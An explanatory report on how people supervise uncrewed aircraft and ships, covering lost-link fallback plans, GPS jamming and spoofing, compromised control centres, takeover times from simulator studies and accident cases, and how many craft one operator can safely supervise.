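In this invented example, an uncrewed cargo aircraft and an uncrewed coastal ship both lose contact. The aircraft's decision time is 10 seconds, while the ship's designer has allowed 60 seconds.

| Time since the last message | Aircraft at 60 metres per second | Ship at 10 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot stays on the route that air traffic control has cleared | Software holds the course and keeps avoiding traffic |
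| 1 second | An alert sounds at the centre, and both ends try to reconnect | The same |
| 5 seconds | The aircraft tries its second network | The ship tries the mobile network, without video |
| 10 seconds | After 600 m, the aircraft enters the lost-link state and signals this by transponder. The pilot telephones air traffic control | The ship has travelled 51 m and is still trying |
| 60 seconds | The aircraft is following its lost-link route, which controllers already have | After 309 m, the ship enters a fallback state and slows down. The operator warns the port's traffic service |
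| 5 minutes | The aircraft turns towards a diversion airfield | The ship leaves the channel for an anchorage chosen in advance |
| 8 minutes | The link returns. The aircraft keeps to its plan until the pilot has checked it and resumed control | The link is still down |
| 20 minutes | The flight continues under the pilot's control | The ship anchors. When the link returns, the operator checks the anchor and the traffic before moving |

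The two limits differ because the aircraft travels twice as far in 10 seconds as the ship does in a minute. A short limit can also trigger the fallback state too often. With the Silver Muse's terminals, a ship that entered a fallback state at every outage would have done so every 22 minutes. A long limit leaves the craft without supervision for longer, so it is safe only if the software can handle whatever might happen in that time.

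Once the link is lost, other people need to know what the aircraft will do. Crewed aircraft have had rules for radio failure for decades. ICAO's 1948 instructions, which IFATCA (2025) quotes, told pilots to stay in good visibility, land as soon as practicable, or follow the flight plan strictly. A controller could therefore predict the path of an aircraft that did not answer. Controllers would find it harder to keep other aircraft clear of a drone that improvised its route home.

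ICAO requires the pilot to act before the aircraft returns to normal control, so that an intermittent link doesn't switch the aircraft back and forth between two plans. The system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft stays on throughout, so the aircraft may evade a fighter sent to inspect it. Diotalevi, who helped lead the work on this problem, reports that the proposed rules include a warning to interceptors about this and add a standard radio phrase for a lost link.

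### Where a craft can safely stop

The anchorage and the diversion airfield in the example are useful only if they are within reach. A drone can land in an empty field, but over a lake it has to keep flying. A ship can anchor in 20 metres of water over sand, but not in mid-ocean, where the water is too deep, though there is usually room to drift. It should not anchor over a subsea cable, and in a narrow strait with a strong current the safest choice may be to carry on slowly until the strait widens.

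The fallback therefore has to change along the route, and the craft has to carry the plan on board because the centre cannot send it after the link fails. IMO wants more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time if the risk assessment calls for it. The ship should also be able to anchor during a fallback without anyone on deck, and its engines and electrical systems should tolerate a lost connection. For aircraft, ICAO requires adequate link service to cover the places used in contingencies. Otherwise a pilot might regain contact with a diverted aircraft and then lose it again on the approach.

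A fallback plan written for a single craft does not cover what happens when many craft lose the same network at once. If twenty ships lose their link and head for the same anchorage, they may arrive together with nobody coordinating them. A centre that runs a fleet should test the fallback plans for all its craft together, ideally with neighbouring operators.

### Jamming and spoofing

Every fallback that requires the craft to travel somewhere depends on an accurate position. Most craft rely on satellite navigation such as GPS, whose signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming overwhelms these signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, which cause the receiver to calculate a wrong position without any warning.

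Jamming is easier to handle than spoofing because the loss of the satellite signal sets off an alert. A ship can then slow down and navigate by radar, while a drone can use cameras or motion sensors for a short time. A spoofed ship may run aground while its display shows it in the middle of the channel, and the operator ashore sees the same false position. The defence is to compare the satellite position with something independent, such as the depth of the water, the radar outline of the coast or the distance the craft could have travelled. A sudden jump of 2 km is easy to catch this way. If the attacker shifts the position by a few metres at a time, the comparison has to be much more precise.

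The worst case is GPS interference while the link is down. A drone that has to return to its base may be unable to find it, and the pilot cannot help. A single jammer can cause both the interference and the lost link if the drone's satellite terminal also uses GPS to work out its position.

Governments agree that signal interference is a growing danger to aviation. In autumn 2025, ICAO's member states passed a resolution urging countries not to jam or spoof signals in ways that affect civil aviation, according to the Council of the EU's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026). ICAO has also been studying when such interference could legally count as an attack on civil aviation. A resolution will not stop military jamming near a war zone, so designers should assume that satellite navigation will sometimes fail.

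### A compromised centre

Someone who wants to misuse a craft can attack the link or the centre. ICAO's security requirements for the link include authentication, encryption and protection against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order, such as "descend", and sends it again later. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, listed the requirements in a document published for its 2023 radio conference.

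These measures do not help if the attacker is inside the centre. The link then works normally, and the false orders carry a valid signature, because a signature proves which console sent an order but not who was using it. One break-in may also give the attacker control of every craft the centre operates.

Chapter 12 of the MASS Code has a procedure for a security breach at an operations centre. The centre needs a way to detect the breach early. A separate mechanism should then isolate the centre and shut down its communications and control. The ship enters a fallback state until it can connect to a secure centre, or another location takes control. That location may be the ship itself if people are on board. Nobody should reconnect the compromised centre until its security has been restored and checked. IMO wants the ship's security plan to state where control will go and how communications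 will resume.

If an attacker ordered three ships out of their channels at night, a second centre in another city could take control. An operator notices course changes that nobody on watch has made and calls the second centre. Staff there cancel the first centre's digital keys, so the ships stop accepting its orders and hold position. The second centre then checks each ship's actual position and takes over one ship at a time. The second centre needs its own keys, trained staff and a network connection that does not pass through the first centre. The owner also has to arrange this backup beforehand, because each ship's official record lists the centres approved to control it.

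The mechanism for cutting off a centre is itself an attractive target, because an attacker who triggered it would stop a whole fleet without having to steer any of the ships. Requiring two people in different places to confirm the order would make this harder but would also slow the response to a real attack. IMO leaves this choice to the designers.

### What the craft has to manage alone

The Navy's boats could drift safely for an hour because they were small and had nobody aboard, but a loaded cargo ship in the Singapore Strait could not, and a drone would have run out of power. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits to the military outweigh the risk of an outage. That may be true of cheap boats in a test area, but those benefits cannot justify a civilian craft that becomes dangerous whenever its link fails.

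A centre can lose contact with all its craft at once, or be taken over by an attacker, so it cannot be their only safeguard. Each craft needs enough autonomy to avoid traffic, find a safe place, and stay safe there until someone can reach it over the link or by boat. Healy's rule at Manna, that safety should never depend on a network, is sound for these basic functions. The centre is still needed, because a person ashore may notice that a ship's position makes no sense when the software has not detected the error.

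Owners can test what happens when the link fails by switching it off during trials, without warning the operator, in the most difficult place the craft will be allowed to work. A tug or a safety pilot should be standing by.

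## Taking control from the automation and passing it between people

An operator can take control of a craft by pressing a button, as long as the link is working. Working out what to do next takes longer, and an operator who has control but does not yet understand the situation can make it worse. This can also happen when one person or centre hands a craft over to another.

### The steps of a takeover

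Suppose an operator ashore is watching three coastal ships, and the software on one of them cannot find a safe way past two fishing boats. The operator has to notice the alert, work out which ship it concerns and bring up the right display. Then they have to find out where the boats are heading, what the ship is already doing about them and whether all its sensors are working. They need to know all this before they can sensibly choose a response, such as slowing down, and give the order. Finally, they need to check that the ship has slowed and that nothing behind it is now too close.

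For the early steps, IMO's code calls for at most one alert per situation where practicable, with a sound that leads the operator to the right screen. A screen that shows alerts for several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. This is the hardest part to design, because the designer has to predict what a surprised operator will need to know.

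People do not always take the steps in this order. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) list the tasks for avoiding a collision, with pressing the takeover button before assessing the risk. If the software does not detect the problem, the operator has to start the takeover without an alert.

### What 20 seconds costs

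The table follows a takeover that lasts 20 seconds. The time for each step is invented.

| Step completed | Time since the alert | Ship at 12 knots has travelled | Aircraft at 250 knots has travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 2 s | 12 m | 260 m |
| Find the right craft | 5 s | 31 m | 640 m |
| Understand the situation | 13 s | 80 m | 1.7 km |
| Choose a response | 16 s | 99 m | 2.1 km |
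| Give the order | 17 s | 105 m | 2.2 km |
| Check the result | 20 s | 123 m | 2.6 km |

The ship has moved less than the length of many cargo ships, but it also responds much more slowly than the aircraft. If it needs 1,000 metres to turn clear of a rock, an operator who takes 20 seconds must get the alert at least 1,120 metres away. An operator who takes three minutes must get it 2,100 metres away. With another ship approaching at the same speed, the gap closes twice as fast. (The link delay usually adds less than a second.)

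*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a 2025 survey by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, gives takeover times of around 20 seconds or more, citing the experiment by Cheng's team and one by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels. Twenty seconds is optimistic because it assumes that the person taking over is already in the control room.

Wróbel and colleagues asked 47 master mariners how long they need to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions when a junior officer calls them. A captain resting in a cabin is in much the same position as the supervisor of an automated ship, since the ship runs without them until something goes wrong. The captains' answers averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. Nine of them said they needed 5 minutes even in an emergency, during which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5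 nautical miles (2.8 km).

In their most stressful emergency, the captains recalled taking 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 minutes available. Captains with more years at sea did not report being any faster. These estimates are from memory and include the walk to the bridge, but they are a reasonable starting point for a centre whose most senior person is on call instead of at a console.

### Attention, skill and the missing senses

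An officer steering a ship constantly makes small corrections, and the ship's response shows whether the officer has understood the wind, current and traffic. A supervisor does not get this feedback. Hours can pass without anything on the screen needing a response, and the supervisor's attention drifts with nothing to show that their understanding of the situation is out of date. According to Wróbel and colleagues, it is widely accepted that people are poor supervisors of highly automated systems for this reason.

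Good automation can make the problem worse. Lynch, Banks and colleagues note in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that operators who overestimate a system's reliability tend to monitor it less carefully. This is hard to correct through training because checking less makes no difference to the result on almost every watch.

Operators can also lose skill. If software handles every ordinary crossing, they get no practice for the unusual ones left to them. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* predicts that these rare decisions will also be more urgent.

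Decisions are also harder without the physical cues that people have on board, as Lynch notes in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*. An engineer on a ship may smell hot insulation before a smoke detector reacts, or hear that a pump is running rough, and a pilot can feel an aircraft sink. Sensors can replace some of these cues, but only those the designers anticipated.

### Testing takeovers on a simulated ferry

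The most useful measurements come from a laboratory study in Trondheim, Norway, in which 32 people supervised simulated vessels and had to step in twice (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024, *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*). The automation detected the critical event and gave them control on one occasion, and they had to detect it themselves on the other. Half of the participants were licensed navigators and half were regular video gamers.

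The researchers varied how long people monitored before the event (5 or 30 minutes), how many vessels they supervised (one or three), how much time they had to prevent a collision (20 or 60 seconds) and whether they had decision support, apparently the on-screen warning that Cheng and colleagues describe. The two papers share several authors and seem to analyse the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

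The simulated ferry, a copy of the real 8.4-metre passenger ferry milliAmpere2, crossed a 100-metre canal at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat travelling at about 5 knots, a situation the automation could not handle. The operator had to switch to manual control and move the ferry with a joystick. The second boat was about 50 metres away when the 20-second limit began, or about 150 metres with the 60-second limit.

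Cheng and colleagues report how often the operators took control before a collision:

| Time available | Ferries supervised | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three, in heavier traffic | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | One | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | Three, in heavier traffic | 100% | 100% |

The experiment had only 32 participants, so each percentage comes from a handful of attempts, and the 0% in particular should not be taken as a general rule. The results still show a clear pattern, in which a minute was always long enough to take control, while 20 seconds was enough only when the task was easy or the operator had help. The researchers chose the 20-second limit after trying it out on volunteers, so the experiment did not show that a takeover takes 20 seconds.

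Cheng and colleagues rated a takeover as adequate only if it met a stricter standard than happening before the collision. Both boats had to be further away than the combined length of the ferry and a boat, about 15 metres. In their statistical model of the data, 69% of takeovers met this standard when operators had 60 seconds available, and 20% did when they had 20 seconds.

Once in control, operators often manoeuvred poorly too. Three sessions ended in a collision after the operator had taken over, and ten more ended in a collision before the operator took over. The model's estimated chance of adequate manoeuvring was only 12%. Manoeuvring was rated adequate only if the operator had a plan and kept a safe distance from both boats.

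Two results were less alarming. Veitch and colleagues found that a longer period of monitoring made people more bored but had only minor effects on performance. The longer period was thirty minutes, which is short compared with a working watch, so this is weak evidence about performance in the fifth hour of a night shift. Navigators did no better than gamers, and Cheng and colleagues found no sign of a difference in takeover time (p = 0.99). But sixteen people in each group are too few to rule out a difference, and moving a small ferry with a joystick is more like playing a video game than bringing a tanker into port would be.

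### An override at the wrong moment

The MASS Code says that a crew member or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to become aware of the situation and take responsibility. It does not specify a number of seconds, which is sensible because it covers both small coasters and large tankers. Each owner therefore has to justify a figure. The code also says that the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple and immediate.

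The two provisions are compatible because the first concerns the operator and the second concerns the override switch. But an operator can use an immediate override before having had ample time, which can lead to a crash, as it did with a British Watchkeeper drone at West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018. Lynch and colleagues reconstructed the crew's decisions from the accident report by the UK's Defence Safety Authority.

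Five people were in the control station: two pilots, an instructor, a spare pilot and someone keeping the log. An automatic system was landing the aircraft, WK050, in a gusty crosswind. The aircraft touched down and drifted off the runway onto the grass. The system had not detected contact with the ground, so it abandoned the landing and began to climb for another attempt, as designed.

A display showed an alert about this, but it was not prominent and nobody noticed it. The crew were watching the video, which showed grass and seemed to be still, and concluded that the aircraft had landed on the grass. The first pilot ordered the aircraft to abandon the landing two or four seconds after it had done so (Lynch and colleagues give both figures), and got no response. Two seconds later the pilot cut the engine. The aircraft fell from 40 feet (12 metres), glided across a road and hit a tree.

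The engine cut worked as an override should, simply and immediately. The pilot pressed the button twice in quick succession, so requiring a second press would not have helped. The pilot needed an unmistakable sign that the aircraft was climbing, which the altitude and climb rate on the neglected display would have given.

Having five people in the room did not help. The first pilot was reading out the stages of the landing, while the second had to watch both the warnings and the video. The crew had turned the reconnaissance camera backwards for landing to protect its lens, which may be why the second pilot at first reported the drift on the wrong side. When the first pilot spoke of cutting the engine, the spare pilot immediately repeated the words. In those last seconds everyone was confirming the same mistake, with nobody assigned to check it against the landing system.

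Lynch and colleagues recommend clearer roles, training for unexpected events, and more prominent alerts, perhaps with sound. They also suggest switching the video off during landing. They inferred what the crew were thinking with the help of four experts, not from interviews with the crew. Three of the five authors worked for Thales UK, which makes the Watchkeeper. Still, they do not blame only the pilot, and the official investigation also found that the display had contributed.

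### Handovers between people

A person handing over control can explain what is going on much better than software can. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, 27 of 37 captains said that the junior officer's handover was effective in their most stressful emergency. Only 18 said the same of the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment, and 11 called them ineffective. An alarm gives the distance to a fishing boat, but an officer can also say that the boat has ignored two radio calls and that its skipper seems not to be looking.

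The simplest handover is a change of shift at the same console. The incoming operator needs to know about open alerts, known faults that the last shift has been working around, and anything the craft is about to do. IMO wants operators to have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre before they take responsibility for a watch. It says the same about a master who takes command, and adds that a ship may have several masters during a voyage but only one at a time. Pilots avoid doubt about who has control with a spoken exchange, in which one says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control", and the same words would work in a control room.

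A transfer to another console or centre also involves equipment. IMO says that the two sides should be able to synchronise all the necessary information and that the ship should never be without control during the transfer. The transfer should also work while a console or centre is failing, because that is when people are most likely to need it, and they are least likely to have time for a briefing then. If smoke forces staff to leave one centre, another can receive control of their ships in seconds, but its master may need several minutes to understand the ships' situation. Meanwhile, the ships could slow down or enter a fallback state. It would also help if the second centre had already been following them.

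### The crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a transfer of control between two consoles in the same room caused a Predator B to crash near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection was using the large uncrewed aircraft to patrol the Mexican border. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured no one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. A lever on the pilot's console controlled the engine's fuel supply. The same lever on the camera operator's console adjusted the lens opening when that console was used to run the camera, but controlled the fuel supply when it was used to fly the aircraft. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot switched control of the aircraft to the other console. The lever there was in the position that shuts off the fuel,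 so the engine stopped.

The pilot did not follow a checklist that required matching the controls on the two consoles before switching. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not work out why, and then shut down the ground equipment that maintained the link, hoping that the aircraft would climb and follow its lost-link route. Without engine power, it could not climb. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, and the crew never regained contact.

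The NTSB blamed the failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station with the pilot. It also criticised the manufacturer's maintenance and the agency's supervision of the programme, because the consoles had frozen repeatedly before and nobody had fixed them.

The pilot noticed the frozen console and acted quickly, but did not check the result against the engine instruments. The pilot then chose lost link as a remedy, which removed any chance of correcting the error. A fallback that works after a communications failure may be useless after an engine failure, so an operator has to know what is wrong before relying on it.

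A checklist does little to prevent mistakes with a lever that has two functions, especially when a console has just frozen and the pilot is in a hurry. A better design would keep the engine at its current setting after a transfer, whatever the lever's position, until the new operator deliberately changes it. Blocking the transfer until both consoles matched would be risky, because a frozen console may be unable to report its settings.

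### Gaining time and using it better

In the ferry experiment, both a warning and a longer time limit led to more timely takeovers. Designers can often provide extra time, for example by making the ship slow down as soon as its software's confidence drops.

Earlier warnings will be wrong more often, because the software has to predict further ahead, and operators who get many needless alerts start to ignore them. They also still have to pay attention, because the software will not warn them of a danger it has missed. Drawing on research on automated cars, Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable activities during quiet periods to keep them alert.

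Better displays may help people understand a situation faster. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation that Gusev and colleagues (2025) developed in Trondheim over seven rounds of design and testing. It began as a single screen in a van and became a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback. The team tried it with milliAmpere1, another small ferry. The cluster, an industry group, says that the design substantially improved situational awareness and reduced mental effort, but gives no figures or takeover times. Lynch and colleagues mention other promising ideas, such as reproducing the sound of the engine room ashore so that engineers can diagnose faults by ear. They also cite a study of an uncrewed boat's controls in which video and sound improved performance on several tasks, although a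 rear camera view could be distracting.

Regular practice is the most obvious remedy but has the least evidence behind it. IMO calls for training and drills, including joint ones for remote operators and any crew on board, but does not say how often. Neither the ferry experiment nor the survey of captains tested whether rehearsing takeovers makes people faster or better at them. Both found that general experience made no measurable difference, which suggests that years at sea do not replace practice at this task.

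The measurements also come from ships. Sixty seconds was enough on the canal, but an aircraft at 250 knots would travel 7.7 km in that time, and the ferry measurements don't show how quickly a pilot on the ground could take control of it.

An owner who wants to justify a figure for "ample time" could run unannounced takeovers in a simulator, at both the start and end of long shifts. The owner should record how long the operator takes to make a sound decision, rather than just to press the button. The owner should also plan for slow responses, not just average ones, because the slowest captain in the survey needed ten minutes in an emergency, more than three times the average.

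## How many aircraft or ships one operator can supervise

How many craft one operator can supervise depends on how often each needs help, how long the help takes and how long the others can safely wait. An operator who needs three minutes to understand a problem on one ship may still solve it in time, but if the same operator supervises nine other ships, none of them can get help during those three minutes.

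### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists, give a formula for it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*:

number of craft = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a craft can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to bring it back up to standard, including time spent working out what is wrong.

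Suppose a ship can run for 18 minutes without attention and then needs 2 minutes of it. The formula gives 18 / 2 + 1 = 10 ships. The operator spends 2 minutes on the first ship and 18 minutes on the other nine, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

This schedule leaves the operator no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator in the example could supervise seven ships.

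A ship may also have to wait for help because the operator is busy with another ship or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. With an average wait of 1 minute, the example gives 18 / (2 + 1) + 1 = 7 ships, and with a wait of 4 minutes it gives only 4.

In a simulation, each operator supervised four military drones. Including the time drones spent waiting for attention reduced the predicted number that one operator could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. In a highly automated version, where operators only had to deal with exceptions, the reduction was still 36%. Automation can shorten the queue of drones waiting for attention, but it doesn't ensure that the operator notices a drone in trouble.

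Both times in the formula vary. Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Neglect time gets shorter as obstacles become more frequent. A ship that can operate unattended for 18 minutes at sea might do so for only 2 minutes in a harbour approach, which would reduce the number of ships given by the formula from ten to two.

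### When several craft need help at once

An operator whose average workload is low can still sometimes have far too much to do. Suppose that each of ten craft needs the operator's full attention 1% of the time, at random and independently of the others. The operator is then busy only about 10% of the time, and the fan-out formula gives a limit of 100 craft.

To find how often two or more need attention together, subtract the chance that none does and the chance that exactly one does:

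1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 = 0.0043

That is 0.43% of the time, or about 37 hours a year at a centre that never closes. If each problem takes six minutes, a new one begins about twice a day while another is still in progress.

| Craft per operator | Average demand on the operator's time | Two or more need attention together | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.43% | 37 |
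| 20 | 20% | 1.7% | 148 |
| 50 | 50% | 8.9% | 783 |
| 100 | 100% | 26% | 2,315 |

Going from 10 craft to 20 doubles the average demand but roughly quadruples the overlap, because the overlap depends on the number of possible pairs of craft, which rises from 45 to 190.

The calculation also assumes that problems are independent, which is often untrue in an emergency. A storm can leave all ten craft needing help at once, and so can a network outage like the one that cut off two dozen US Navy vessels in August 2025. If every problem had a shared cause, the same 1% would mean 88 hours a year with all ten craft in trouble at the same time, although the average demand on the operator would still be 10%. At 2 minutes per craft, the last one would wait 18 minutes. A hovering drone may not have enough battery to wait that long, though an anchored ship probably can.

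### Twelve air taxis or 76 delivery drones

NASA studies what it calls m:N operations, in which m pilots share a larger number of aircraft, N. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) examines the simplest case, one pilot with 4 to 12 air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. The pilot had to talk to air traffic control by radio about seven times per flight.

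The call lengths came from an earlier NASA simulation, in which 12 licensed pilots handled either 4 or 12 aircraft. When handling 12 aircraft, they rated their workload close to the top of the scale. Saephan and Sadler then ran 1,000 half-hour computer simulations for each fleet size.

| Air taxis per pilot | Time spent on calls | Average wait before a call | Longest queue in a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
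| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 1.4 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft made waits almost ten times as long. In one run with 12 aircraft, the pilot was on the radio for eleven and a half minutes without a break. The waits are rough estimates from a standard formula that assumes the length of calls varies a lot. With calls of equal length, as in the simulation, they would be about half as long. On the other hand, the simulated pilot switched between aircraft instantly, which no real pilot can do. The simulation also included no aircraft faults, so a pilot with 12 aircraft would have to deal with faults and everything else except routine calls in only a fifth of the time.

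*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator study by Oregon State University and the drone company Wing. Six Wing pilots each completed two one-hour sessions, one with about 30 drones in the air and the other with an average of 76 and a maximum of 96. The researchers estimated workload from measurements such as heart rate, eye movements and speech. They found no significant difference in workload between the sessions, and it generally stayed in the normal range. A computer model of the same tasks had predicted overload in both sessions.

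The drones flew their deliveries without help, and the pilots mostly watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather. A pilot who sees a storm coming can pause the whole system with one decision, whether it has 30 drones in the air or 90. By contrast, each extra air taxi adds its own radio calls. This fits research presented in 2025 to NASA's working group on the subject. According to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, the research indicated that communication affects human performance more than the number of aircraft does. Commercial UAV News reports that the group also looks at traffic density, the size of the area and the operator's role.

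Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that they "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. The study had only six pilots, and all of them did the session with more drones second, after an hour's practice. No drone developed a fault that needed individual attention, so the study didn't test simultaneous emergencies.

The study did show how a pilot can miss something that affects the whole fleet. Near the end of each session, a weather report on the screen changed to show high winds or low cloud, and the pilots were supposed to pause operations. They knew roughly when an update was due but often took some time to notice it. A few had still not paused when the researchers questioned them several minutes later. The report was plain text on a slide, so a proper alert might have solved the problem.

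### Several ships, one operator

The main simulator evidence for ships is the Trondheim ferry experiment, in which people with only 20 seconds to act did much worse when supervising three ferries than one. The heavier traffic in the three-ferry sessions may explain part of the difference. Only one ferry needed help at a time, so the experiment tested how well people divide their attention but not how they handle two emergencies at once.

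A study of road vehicles, *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to that. Its 23 participants had 120 seconds to guide between one and four simulated cars through roadworks, with all the requests for help arriving at the same moment. They could handle several requests, but their performance got worse. The software could send up to seven requests at once, but the researchers stopped at four because their own trials had shown that four was already very demanding.

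People preferred choosing from paths that the software suggested, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw the path with a mouse. An operator with several ships would probably also save time by choosing between two or three safe manoeuvres worked out by the software. The operator would have more time to decide than with a car at 120 km/h, but a wrong choice can do more damage.

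In December 2025, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues wrote in *Foundation models on the bridge* that they knew of no published demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. They had a reason to stress this gap, since their paper presents software, tested on a single vessel, that is meant to help fill it. They also knew the field well, because one of them had worked on the ferry experiment.

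The best candidate for a counterexample is the later SEAMLESS fleet demonstration, which used real vessels in the Oslofjord in May 2026. However, Krogness's account, which comes from the project's side, gives no takeover times, error rates or workload figures, and it describes a crew ashore rather than one operator. The three Norwegian ships that share a chief engineer ashore don't disprove the claim either, because their navigators are still on board.

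The claim therefore still seems right, but it doesn't rule out supervising several ships, which Ocean Infinity says small teams already do in the Middle East. A convincing demonstration would need published results from long watches in ordinary traffic, with unannounced faults on two ships at once.

### Ratios in use and approved

Drone companies already work with higher ratios than any experiment on ships has tried.

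| Company | Drones per pilot | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|
| Zipline | 100 | The company's own list of approvals, 2026 |
| Wing, in Logan City, Australia | 50 | Newsletter report of an approval, May 2026 |
| Flytrex, near Dallas | Up to 10 in use | A pilot's account, 2026 |
| Wing, in the United States | More than one | FAA waiver, 2025 |
| Hylio (farm drones, for comparison) | 3 | FAA exemption, March 2024 |

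The evidence for the two highest figures is weak. Zipline (2026), a delivery company that flies in Arkansas and Texas, lists its ratio on a slide that ICAO published. Wing's Australian figure comes from JLW Newsletter's *Logistics & Drone Delivery*, which attributes the approval to the country's Civil Aviation Safety Authority.

The lowest figure is for much heavier aircraft. Hylio's petition, summarised in the FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024), concerned farm drones of more than 55 pounds (25 kg). The pilot must also keep them in sight, according to *UAS "Advanced Operations" Exemptions* (2024), an article from the agricultural aviation trade association NAAA. This limits how many aircraft one person can supervise, however good the software is.

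These ratios limit how many drones each pilot can have in the air at once, and a company may own many more. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has an FAA waiver for six per pilot. Each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, so the company calculates that one pilot position can support at least 18 drones, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. This works only if no more than six fly at the same time. If alarms at every site launched all 18 at once, the company would need three pilots.

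The United States had seven certified drone delivery operators by the end of 2025, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026). That strategy sets goals up to 2030 but doesn't propose a standard ratio, so for now each company negotiates its own. An approved ratio shows what a regulator allowed under certain conditions, but it is weak evidence of how a pilot would cope if a tenth of the drones (ten, in Zipline's case) needed help at once.

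### Sorting alerts and sharing the work

When several craft send alerts at once, the operator first has to decide which one to help. The IMO wants operators to be able to sort alerts by ship and judge how urgent each alert is. The most useful measure of urgency is probably the time left before an accident. A ship that will hit a rock in four minutes should come before one with a dead engine in open water, even if the engine failure set off more alerts.

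Under the MASS Code, an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. This makes sense because a small fault on each of ten ships can be the first sign of a failure at the centre or in the network. The code doesn't specify how to combine this with its principles of giving one alert per situation and sorting alerts by ship. For a network outage, a good display might show one alarm above a list of the affected ships, starting with the one that needs action soonest.

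The operator can then pass some of the ships to a colleague at another workstation. IMO says that only the person in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge its alerts, and that actions at one workstation should be visible at other workstations where that information is needed. Otherwise two people may work on the same ship and leave another unattended because each assumes the other is looking after it.

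Operators are overloaded much less often if they share craft, provided that problems are independent. If two operators each supervise ten craft separately, and each craft needs attention 1% of the time, at least one operator has two or more problems at once for about 75 hours a year. If they share all twenty craft, they run short only when three or more need attention at once, about 9 hours a year. Adding a reserve operator to a single group of ten reduces the time that group is short of operators from 37 hours a year to about 1.

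The drawback is that each operator must be able to take over any of the craft, including ones they haven't been watching. Reserve staff also spend most of their time waiting, so owners will be tempted to give them other work or let them go home, but an operator who has to drive in from home would arrive too late to help with a drone.

SEAMLESS relies on this kind of sharing. When several ships have problems at the same time, responsibility passes to another crew ashore, and Krogness writes that human judgement is essential then. The receiving crew starts without knowing the situation, and the captains in the survey needed almost three minutes on average to get ready to make decisions in an emergency. It may be better for the first crew to keep the ship whose problem it already understands and hand over the ships without problems, which can wait while the new crew catches up. If two ships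 are both in serious trouble, the first crew should hand over the less urgent one. The second crew may not be free, though, if a storm has hit its ships too.

An airspace closure can also affect many aircraft at once. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) describes a NASA experiment in which several operators managed a fleet of delivery drones together and had to reroute multiple drones when airspace suddenly closed. The experiment tested whether automation could keep the operators' workload manageable. Automation probably has to do most of the rerouting in such events, because a centre can't keep a reserve operator for every drone.

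Staggering departures reduces predictable peaks in workload. If ten ships each need half an hour of close attention on arrival, one operator can bring them in one after another over five hours, but not all at once. The air taxi simulations support this. With the same number of aircraft, the longest queues tended to form in runs where the pilot was least busy overall, because the calls came in bunches. Staggering has commercial limits, since a port may be accessible only at high water and most lunch orders for drone delivery come in at about the same time.

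### Staffing plans under the MASS Code

IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Instead, a centre should have a minimum safe manning document for each ship it operates, stating the staff needed to run that ship from the centre. These staffing levels have to cover fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation.

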